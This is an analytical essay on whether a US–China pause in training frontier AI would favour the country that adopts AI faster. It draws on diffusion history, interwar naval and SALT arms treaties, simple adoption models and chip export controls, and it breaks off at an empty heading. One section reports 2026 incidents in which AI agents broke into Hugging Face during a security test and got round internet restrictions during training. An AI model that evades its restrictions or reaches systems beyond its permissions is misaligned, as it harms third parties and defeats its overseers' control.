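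Economists who studied Soviet industry blamed its poor adoption of new technology more on incentives than on a shortage of skills, since the Soviet Union trained enormous numbers of engineers. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and stopping a production line to install new equipment put the bonus at risk. Customers had few other suppliers, so managers lost little by keeping the old method. The Soviet case therefore supports Ding's view that a country can be good at inventing technology but bad at adopting it, though it raises doubts about his emphasis on engineering education. It is also an imperfect guide to China, where most companies compete for customers.

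The Soviet Union remained a military superpower despite weak adoption of new technology in its civilian economy. It matched American nuclear forces, though weak adoption may have made its own forces harder to pay for. This fits Ding's warning that his theory applies better to economic growth than to military strength.

### A test across many countries

Ding's three rivalries are a small sample, and he chose them himself, so his book adds a statistical test, covering more countries, of whether those with better training in software engineering also computerised more. Wei and Solingen see this as a check on whether the theory holds beyond the great powers, and Drezner considers the book's quantitative evidence a strength.

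Such comparisons are difficult because countries with many software engineers tend to have other advantages too. *The Determinants of the Global Digital Divide*, a separate study of computer and internet use in 161 countries between 1999 and 2001, attributes most of the gap between countries to differences in income. In most versions of the analysis, computer use also has a statistically significant relationship with years of schooling, illiteracy, electricity consumption, telephone lines and the quality of regulation, but not with trade openness or the price of telecommunications.

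The link with schooling gives Ding some support, but years of schooling are a much broader measure than the supply of engineers, and the data cover only three years early in the spread of the internet. The importance of income fits his argument less well. In the figures he and Kang use, China's output per person is only about a sixth of the American level. If rich countries adopt new technology faster simply because they can afford it, the United States would start a pause with an advantage unrelated to its universities.

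Seow instead asks how anyone knows that a technology has spread. Systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy, and officials have reasons to exaggerate. Ding answers with the same patent counts he offers Drezner, but these show little about how well anyone uses a technology. Ding seems to share Seow's worry, since he told ECIPE that some Chinese hospitals' announcements that they had integrated DeepSeek were publicity stunts.

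### How long adoption has taken

Electricity is the best-known example of a long delay in adoption. Zénobe Gramme demonstrated a practical dynamo in Paris in 1871, and Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

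Part of the reason was the layout of the factories. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners first used electricity for group drive, in which one motor powered a cluster of machines through a shorter shaft. This saved some energy but left most of the work as it was. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping its neighbours, and put up lighter buildings that had no heavy shafts to support. They discovered these advantages through years of trial and error.

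Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. It estimates an even longer average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, though newer technologies have arrived sooner. Existing AI models have arrived in both the United States and China, so the lag that would matter in a pause is from first use to thorough use. Ding cites research by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new methods now spread faster between leading firms in different countries, while each country's other firms fall further behind.

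Ding thinks the whole process has shortened "a little bit" over time. Computers still took decades to affect productivity, which is why the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Fredrik Erixon, who interviewed Ding for ECIPE, suggested that the delay might even grow. Fields such as healthcare now depend on much more specialised training than before, and a new technology can make some of that training worthless, so more people could lose from its adoption.

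Ding dates the present wave of AI from 2012, when a deep-learning program called AlexNet beat older methods at recognising images. He expects no large effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI fastest. A two-year pause beginning in early 2027 would end before then.

A simple calculation shows what such delays would mean for a pause. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again towards the end. In the simplest version, the share of eventual users who have adopted is 1/(1 + e^(−rt)), where t is the number of years since the halfway point and r sets the speed. Suppose two countries are both halfway. The slower one takes 40 years to go from 10% to 90%, which makes r about 0.11, and the faster one takes 20. These are the percentage-point leads that the faster country would have after pauses of different lengths:

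| Length of pause | Lead at these speeds | Lead if both adopt four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | About 1 | About 5 |
| Two years | About 5 | About 15 |

The speeds are invented, and starting at the halfway point overstates what a country could gain during a pause, because adoption moves fastest there. Few organisations have yet rebuilt their work around AI, so the real curves are probably still in their slow early part. At the historical pace, even a country that adopted twice as fast as its rival would gain little from a two-year pause. A short pause would reward the better adopter only if AI spread several times faster than electricity did.

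Drezner's complaint that such delays keep politicians from using the theory applies here too, since a government would have to start preparing for a pause long before it began. Ding replies that the workforce programmes in America's 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, best known for subsidising chip factories, are the right kind of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full. He adds that even short-sighted politicians can avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of American AI engineers. He sees his own job as finding out how technology changes the balance of power, and leaves it to politicians to act on the findings.

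### Technologies that kept improving

These technologies all kept improving as they spread. Steam engines burned less coal for the same work, machine tools became more precise, and electricity became cheaper. From the 1970s, the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years, so a firm that had no use for a computer in 1980 might have had good reason to buy one in 1995. Firms adopted partly because they had learned how to use the technology and partly because it had become better and cheaper, and the historical record does not separate the two causes.

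This weakens the comparison with a training pause. American firms may have done well in the 1990s because they were good at reorganising their work around computers, or because they were quick to replace old machines with new ones. Skill at reorganising would still help during a pause, but quick replacement would help much less because there would be no better model to buy.

Factory electrification comes closest to an example of gains from a technology that already existed. Engineers had known how to build electric motors for decades before most factories gave each machine its own, and much of the benefit came from rearranging the work. This suggests that today's models could offer considerable gains that nobody has yet realized. But motors also improved and power prices fell during those decades, and both changes gave owners who had held back a reason to reconsider.

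A technology that stopped changing might also be easier to copy. While it is still changing, the firms that use it most keep learning things their rivals don't yet know. Once it stops, the best ways of using it would gradually become known, and the slower country could adopt them without repeating the trial and error. That would shrink the faster country's lead even before both countries had got all they could out of the technology. Governments have frozen parts of their military competition before, but those agreements limited weapons, and none halted a technology that was still spreading through civilian industry.

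## What rivals did when one part of a competition was frozen

Twice in the twentieth century, rival powers agreed to stop competing in a weapon they prized but not in closely related ones. Both times, they then built more of the weapons the agreement allowed. A training pause might similarly push the United States and China toward adopting existing AI, although the agreements weren't the only reason the earlier rivals changed what they built.

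### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned bigger battle fleets. The General Board, a council of senior American naval officers, wanted the American and British fleets to reach a million tons each and the Japanese fleet 600,000, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991). At the 1921 Washington conference, the American delegation instead proposed that all three countries stop at about half those levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 followed that plan, setting the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 and, with few exceptions, barring new battleships for ten years.

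The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies promptly built up to that limit. The first two American classes came in just under 10,000 tons. StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, concludes that the maximum had become a minimum.

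The table shows the three navies' plans for cruisers with 8-inch guns. The 1927 figures are from Braisted, and the others are from a 1930 answer to Parliament by Britain's navy minister.

| | British Empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or planned, 1927 | 13 | 8, of which 2 begun | 8 |
| Planned just before the 1930 treaty | 18 | 23 | More than 12 |
| Allowed by the 1930 treaty | 15 | 15 before 1936, then up to 18 | 12 |

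The 1927 figures cover only 10,000-ton ships, while Japan's 12 include four smaller ones, so Japanese plans grew less than the table suggests.

In a message to Congress in February 1927, President Calvin Coolidge wrote that competition "stifled" in battleships was bound to appear sooner or later in the types of ship that had no limits. He did not think a race had begun, but he noticed people at home and abroad calling for more ships because other countries were building them. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva that summer to limit cruisers. The Americans proposed at most 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, while the British wanted about twice that. The talks failed, and the American heavy cruiser programme then grew from eight ships to 23. The London Naval Treaty capped cruisers in 1930, eight years after the 1922 battleship agreement.

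The battleship treaty probably explains only part of the cruiser building that followed. Britain wanted many cruisers to patrol its trade routes whatever happened to battleships. The United States began just two heavy cruisers in the five years after signing, and its rush to build more followed the failed talks in Geneva. The competition also became smaller as it moved to cruisers. By 1929 the whole American cruiser programme came to just over 300,000 tons, while the treaty held the American battle fleet about 465,000 tons below what the General Board had asked for. Congress might never have paid for the Board's fleet, so the actual reduction was probably smaller.

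Some resources moved directly from the frozen activity to another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Japan finish a few half-built capital ships as aircraft carriers, and each completed two. The negotiators had treated the battleship as the measure of naval power, but carriers decided the main naval battles of the Pacific war two decades later.

The treaty also caused disputes that could easily recur under a training pause. The American navy wanted to modify some of its existing battleships so that their guns could point higher and fire further, and it argued bitterly with the British about whether the treaty allowed this. If a pause allowed fine-tuning or better agent software, the US and China could each accuse the other of making a new model out of an old one.

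Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a smaller share of battleship tonnage only after the United States promised not to build new fortifications west of Hawaii. Even with that concession, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A pause that froze each country's models at their current level would have the same weakness, because it would keep China behind. China might demand a similar concession for agreeing to this, most obviously looser export controls on chips. A pause that set a single ceiling for both countries would let China catch up to that ceiling.

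### Missile launchers and warheads

In May 1972, as part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that froze their long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union could have about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

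Engineers had recently learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, an arrangement called MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles". The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles on land with a model that carried three, and fitted most of its submarines with missiles that carried about ten. The Soviet Union began flight tests of its own MIRV missiles in 1973 and deployed them about two years later. The number of American missile launchers did not change, but by the Defense Department's count, which includes bombs carried by aircraft, American strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,200 in 1979. Soviet warheads rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000 over the same period.

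This growth began before the freeze. The United States tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed the first in 1970. American officials had justified them partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A second treaty, signed on the same day as the freeze, sharply limited those defences, but the deployments continued. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs a few years earlier. The case is therefore better evidence that existing programmes continue under a freeze than that a freeze creates new ones. AI adoption is also already under way in both the United States and China.

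Negotiators left warheads out partly because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States was also ahead in MIRVs and had little desire to give up that lead. The lead did not last, because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union could destroy American missiles in their silos. A country that signed a training pause because it believed it was better at adoption could make the same mistake of assuming its lead would last.

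The next agreement, SALT II, limited missiles with multiple warheads in 1979. The Senate never approved it, but both countries largely kept to it for several years. Negotiators thus took seven years to extend limits to multiple warheads and eight to extend them to cruisers. At that pace, a two-year training pause would end long before the two countries agreed to limit adoption, even if they wanted to.

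AI also differs from both cases because a country could more easily cheat on the freeze itself. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared a pause to nuclear arms control in June 2026 but said training was much easier to hide than a missile silo.

### Why AI adoption is a different kind of competition

A warship is useful mainly against an opponent. Each new Japanese cruiser weakened the American position in the Pacific, which gave the United States a reason to build another. A hospital in Chengdu that uses AI to schedule operations does not harm a hospital in Cleveland, which could copy the idea. Most firms adopt AI to cut costs or sell more, whatever firms in the other country do. Fear of a rival would therefore drive adoption less than it drove shipbuilding. That fear would matter more in the armed forces and in export markets,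 and it could persuade governments to subsidise adoption.

Cruisers were also a partial substitute for battleships, since a navy that couldn't build battleships could spend the money on cruisers. Freezing battleships could therefore hardly have made cruisers less attractive. But AI adoption benefits from training, so a training freeze could discourage some firms from adopting AI.

Chinese developers' response to a shortage of advanced chips is the closest parallel in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their pursuit of other kinds of progress to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus, so the shortage is only part of the explanation. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his written testimony, he says they want to use AI as a tool (Chan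 2026). The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* also notes China's emphasis on application, and describes the contest as one over how societies work and make decisions.

JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. On that account, a pause would shift the competition to areas China had already prioritized. The United States would have more money and people to redirect, though, because it has put more of both into the frontier.

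### How a pause could speed adoption or slow it

During a pause, training chips could serve users, and researchers who design training runs could build software around existing models or help customers use them. If Ding is right that adoption depends more on many competent engineers than on a few brilliant ones, the researchers' new work would add little to the US or Chinese economy. Many researchers would also stay in their current roles, because their employers would want them ready when training resumed.

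Money could have a larger effect. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* suggests that Amodei's call for a slowdown helped change what Wall Street expects of Anthropic. A company under less pressure to finance an expensive new model could spend more on adapting its current one for banks or factories.

But investors might provide less money. *Virtual Fireside*, from the Chinese AI newsletter AI Proem, says that data-centre spending by the seven largest American technology companies is heading towards a trillion dollars, is mostly funded by debt, and relies on a few AI laboratories as customers. A slowdown would trigger a stock-market correction, according to Continuations, a blog that favours a US–China deal. The data centres would remain, and their owners might have to rent them out cheaply, as owners of fibre-optic cable did after the dot-com crash. Adoption could then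 speed up at first but run short of computing capacity later.

American companies may be more exposed to this. *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, says that American companies need their models to make money, while Chinese companies spread the models first and expect to earn from what people build on them. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google or Microsoft, which have large older businesses to support them. Chinese companies have been raising money too. The same commentary reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, secured $29.6 billion in loans for its AI spending, and that Alibaba sold HK$80 billion in new shares to pay for AI infrastructure.

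As the discussion of diffusion theory explained, some customers would stop waiting for the next model during a pause, and they would also have more reason to compare prices. Kumari cites data from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, showing that several Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models still do better on the hardest tasks. A firm might now pay more for an American supplier because it expects the next model to do work that no current model can. A pause would remove that reason, although American models would keep their advantage on the hardest tasks while it lasted.

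Rules meant to make AI safer could slow adoption, because governments rarely regulate only training. Geo News reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, counts a White House plan to vet frontier models among the measures that could slow the race without a formal pause. China already requires safety and content reviews before release, but not for later changes to a model, according to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*.

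Pre-release reviews would matter less in a training pause, since there would be few new models to review. Rules about use, such as a requirement that a person approve an agent's payments, would be a greater burden because they would apply to every firm every day. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". Someone would have to decide which applications were safe, and a public frightened enough to support a pause might want strict standards.

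### The interruptions of 2026

Two pauses at OpenAI were a small test of what happens to a company's business when it stops training. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused again in September after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. The second pause also covered evaluation and some inference with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Customers could still use OpenAI's products.

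Meanwhile OpenAI's reported revenue rose. On 13 August The Business Times put it at more than $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). The two figures may not be comparable, because a run rate usually multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, while recurring revenue leaves out one-off sales.

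Even if the increase was real, the pauses don't explain it. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, between the two reports, as AFP noted in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Customers were also paying for models that OpenAI had trained earlier, so a gap in training in August could hardly have reduced sales that month. The episode shows that a company can stop some training for a few weeks without an immediate fall in sales, but a long pause would test whether sales could keep growing without a new model.

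In June, Washington placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and suspended foreign access to them. Customers abroad had to use older American models or buy elsewhere. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said the industry was frozen in place, waiting for a clearer policy. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati minister, thought it was too early to know the effect.

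Usage records show a shift towards Chinese models around that time. OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to models from many companies, publishes weekly rankings. In April, four of its six most-used models were Chinese, according to Graylin. By July, the top six were all Chinese, as was one other model in the top ten, according to AI Proem. OhmyNews reported that Chinese companies' share among the top 50 models reached about 69% by late October.

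However, the shift had begun well before the suspension. OhmyNews also reports that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) The June order did not cut off American firms, so they must have had another reason to use Chinese models, and AI Proem attributes the shift to price. Switching models is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, whereas large companies often buy directly from a developer under contract. American models still led in spending.

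A better test would compare Anthropic's foreign customers before and after the suspension with American customers who kept their access. If the foreign customers moved to Chinese models faster, the suspension would probably be the cause. Anthropic and its resellers may have the necessary records, but the public rankings don't separate the two groups.

Both cases are limited by how short they were. Firms don't retrain staff or rewrite procedures because a supplier has stopped training for two weeks, particularly when they expect it to start again. OpenAI's competitors also kept working, so its customers could still hope for a better model from another company, which would not be possible in a pause that bound both countries for years.

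### Who would gain from a slowdown

American politicians who oppose a slowdown are mostly thinking of one by the United States alone. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. In 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, puts the American lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts".

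According to TechRadar, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he says that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. He therefore wants tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead and allow a longer slowdown.

ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours question how much a slowdown by the United States alone would help China. ChinaTalk concludes that Washington could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with Beijing, because Chinese laboratories rely on following American work. It also says that revenue lost by American laboratories would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

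Events in the autumn gave this argument some support. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, then reportedly delayed its releases, and the gap in capability could widen to nine months. But according to the article, a widely used ranking had also changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores and may explain part of the apparent slip.

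*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who believe that American companies want China to slow down while they carry on. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says that leading companies that find it harder to stay ahead naturally want everyone else to slow down, but that no company will actually do so. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the safety argument a cover for investors who have not got the overwhelming lead they paid for. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blames American zero-sum thinking and calls for coordination among major economies.

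Trump and Ma are talking about different policies. Trump expects China to gain if it ignores an American slowdown, and Ma expects the United States to gain if a slowdown restrains China while American companies carry on. Neither addresses a pause that binds both countries equally. Amodei's request for tighter chip controls gives Ma's suspicion some basis, but Ma infers the companies' motives without direct evidence.

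People who propose a mutual slowdown usually argue for it on grounds of safety. The essay covered by Axios' *First look* (2026) proposes a verified US–China agreement that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* explains that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Kumari reports that Amodei considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder again, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. Amodei would accept only agreements with strong verification, or ones so limited that cheating could not give either side a decisive military advantage.

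Continuations suggests that China could use a pause to build up demand at home and rely less on exports, while the United States could fix the energy and permitting rules that restrict its growth. It also calls for both countries to accept a coarse agreement that inspectors can verify, and to let other nations build enough data centres to serve their own people.

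## Calculating the balance when models stop improving

A country can benefit from a technology by using it widely or by continuing to buy better versions, and historical data combine the two effects. A simple mathematical model can separate them. It cannot predict what the United States or China would gain from a pause, but it shows which facts matter most, and researchers have estimated some of those.

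### Two invented countries

Let a country's gain from AI at a given moment be the value of its best model per use, q, multiplied by the share of suitable work that uses it, s(t):

gain = q × s(t)

The share follows the S-shaped curve of the historical calculation, written here so that it starts from a known share s₀ and grows at rate r:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀) / s₀) × e^(−rt))

All the numbers in this example are invented. Country A's model is worth 100 per use and country B's is worth 85. Both countries use AI for 20% of suitable work, so A starts with a gain of 20 and B with 17. B's organisations adopt AI faster, at a rate of 0.7 a year against A's 0.4, so after two years B uses AI for 50% of suitable work and A for 36%.

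If a pause freezes both models, B overtakes A after about nine months and leads 42.8 to 35.7 after two years. If the race continues and B's model falls to 60% of A's, A leads 35.7 to 30.2, although B still adopts faster. A's models would also improve in a race, so both countries would gain more than these figures show. B might be richer in the race than in the pause while falling further behind A.

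A chip shortage can reverse the result of the pause. If B has only enough chips to serve 30% of its suitable work, it catches up after nine months, reaches that limit almost immediately, and falls behind again about two weeks later.

| After two years | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, B has enough chips | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| Race continues, B's model falls to 60 | 35.7 | 30.2 |
| Pause, B's chips serve only 30% of the work | 35.7 | 25.5 |
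| Pause that lets B's model catch up to 100 | 35.7 | 50.3 |

B's advantage is smaller and less lasting than it looks in the first row. B gains 20% more than A at the end of the second year, but only 6% more over the full two years, because it trails for the first nine months. Both countries eventually approach full adoption, which leaves the quality of their models as the only difference between them, and A retakes the lead after about seven and a half years.

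The ratio between the two gains has two parts:

B's gain / A's gain = (B's quality / A's quality) × (B's adoption / A's adoption)

A pause holds the relative value of the two countries' models constant. If B's model would have stayed at 85% of A's without a pause, the pause doesn't change the ratio of their gains unless it changes how fast they adopt. Suppose both models doubled in value during a race. After two years, B would gain 85.6 and A 71.5, so B would still be 20% ahead. A pause therefore helps the better adopter only if its rival's models would otherwise have pulled away. If B had been catching up, the pause would hurt it. With a model worth 95 instead of 85, B would gain 47.8 after two years instead of 42.8. Most measurements from 2026 show the gap between Chinese and US models narrowing, at least until the autumn.

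### Replacing the invented numbers

At these adoption rates, B is ahead after two years as long as its model is worth more than 71 on a scale where A's is worth 100. A race would change the leader only if it pushed the value of B's model below 71.

To judge how likely that is, one has to turn a lag in months into a loss of value. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, allows a rough conversion. Workers with AI were about 1.81 times as productive as workers without it, and each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. If L is the lag in years, the older model's benefit, as a share of the newer one's, is:

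(1.81 × 0.92^L − 1) / 0.81

A lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, gives about 89%. A lag of fourteen months, the widest Epoch measured, gives about 79%. B's model would fall to 60 only if the lag exceeded two years. On this measure, the race in the example is an extreme case, and B would probably lead after two years with or without a pause.

The conversion is an average over tasks that both models can do. The older model is no use for a job that only the newer one can do, however short the lag. The conversion also assumes that models keep improving at the pace of recent years, so it would understate the leader's advantage if AI began to speed up its own development.

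The adoption rates matter just as much. If a pause cut B's rate from 0.7 to about 0.53, perhaps because its firms saw no point in adopting a model that would not improve, B would have no lead after two years.

Few researchers have tried to estimate these rates for both countries. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated the effect of AI on both economies with rates of 0.38 for China and 0.30 for the United States. At those rates, A in the example above would lead B by 31.3 to 29.6 after two years. B would draw level after about four years, but the two would be practically tied, since B would lead by less than half a point and fall behind again a little after the sixth year.

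Both rates rest on weak evidence. Qian and Liu took the Chinese rate from the spread of the internet in China between 2001 and 2011. They set the American rate lower because, in one survey, a smaller share of American organisations used generative AI. They also put the halfway point of the American curve two years before China's. If their curves were right, China's would not pass America's until around the middle of 2032.

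The simulation favours the United States when AI assists human workers. When AI produces things on its own, Chinese output grows faster and could eventually overtake American output. This is partly because Qian and Liu assume that Chinese models improve while the quality of American ones stays constant. A treaty that set a single ceiling for both countries, the case in the last row of the table, would have the same effect. Followers can close in on a fixed target quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

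### Who has the chips

The 30% ceiling in the example stands for a simple fraction:

ceiling = (compute available for inference × uses per unit of compute) / uses that full adoption would need

Nobody knows the denominator, because it depends on how much work turns out to be suitable for AI and how much computing each task takes. Estimates exist for the other quantities, mostly as ratios between the United States and China.

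ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours uses the same ratio, but for the two countries as a whole. Parrack put the ratio between the countries at nine, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a ratio of five. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that put the American share of global compute at about 74%. The estimates differ in date, in whether they compare laboratories or countries, and probably in how they convert between kinds of chip.

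A white paper from a Chinese government research academy, quoted by Qian and Liu, reverses the order, giving China 39% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31%. These totals might include many chips that are too slow or too scattered to run a large model for millions of people. According to David Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that they are short of computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the white paper's figures.

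Adoption depends on how much compute a country has relative to the work it has to do, and China has far more workers. By Qian and Liu's figures, it employs about 770 million people, against 159 million in the United States. If the United States had five times as much compute as China, it would have about 24 times as much per worker. If it had 16 times as much, it would have about 77 times as much per worker. Both per-worker figures overstate the difference in what workers can use, because American data centres also serve customers in much of the rest of the world.

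The gap in new chips is even wider. Feith cites IFP's estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or between 1% and 2% of the American total.

Chinese figures sound much larger because they count chips rather than computing power. Chan (2026) told the House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips during the year. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own chips. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, Huawei's 750,000 chips would equal 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's best, which is within IFP's range. Feith was arguing for tighter controls, but his estimate doesn't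 depend on that argument.

Chinese output could grow quickly from this low base. Chan reports that Chinese foundries aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. They can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so they print each layer in several passes on older machines. This spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one. Even so, domestic chips made up about 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held more than 90% before 2023.

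Money limits China as well. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that sanctions had made their compute about 60% more expensive. If American companies paid the unsanctioned price, Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much compute.

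China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it built the equivalent of the entire American grid. A lack of power could therefore slow American data centres, while China could have spare power but too few chips to use it. Both shortages might ease during a pause of several years.

### The limits of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting round its export restrictions through data centres in third countries.

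An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or their subsidiaries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that export rules use to add up the speed of chips. The threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and linked data centres count as one. Centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user is an American company.

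Twelve million units is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very little for companies with hundreds of millions of users. ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours.

The rule would therefore restrict adoption as well as training. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, are exempt unless they include generative models. A Chinese company that wanted to serve chatbot customers from a large data centre in Malaysia would need that centre to hold a licence, even if the company never trained a model there.

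Open-weight models are a partial way around the rule because it applies based on where the customer is headquartered, not who made the model. An Indian bank could still run Alibaba's Qwen on rented American chips. The rule would then reduce Chinese cloud companies' foreign earnings more than it reduced foreign use of Chinese models.

The H200, Nvidia's second-tier product, is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence for use inside China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had placed few orders because China was trying to build up its own supply, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If so, China's chip shortage is partly the result of Beijing's choice to protect its chipmakers, which it could reverse during a pause.

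The first reported effects fit the purpose of the rule. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, says that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, presumably some of the capacity that Chinese companies used to rent. It also reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. The rule is only weeks old, and its deadline for existing data centres has not passed yet.

Two analyses from before the rule suggest that chip controls hinder adoption more than invention. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from producing highly competitive models, but may have made those models harder to deploy at scale. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that controls can affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A company can gather enough chips for one important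 run, but it needs chips every day to serve its users. A training pause would end the competition to train better models and leave the competition in adoption, where chip controls hurt China more.

### Moving chips from training to inference

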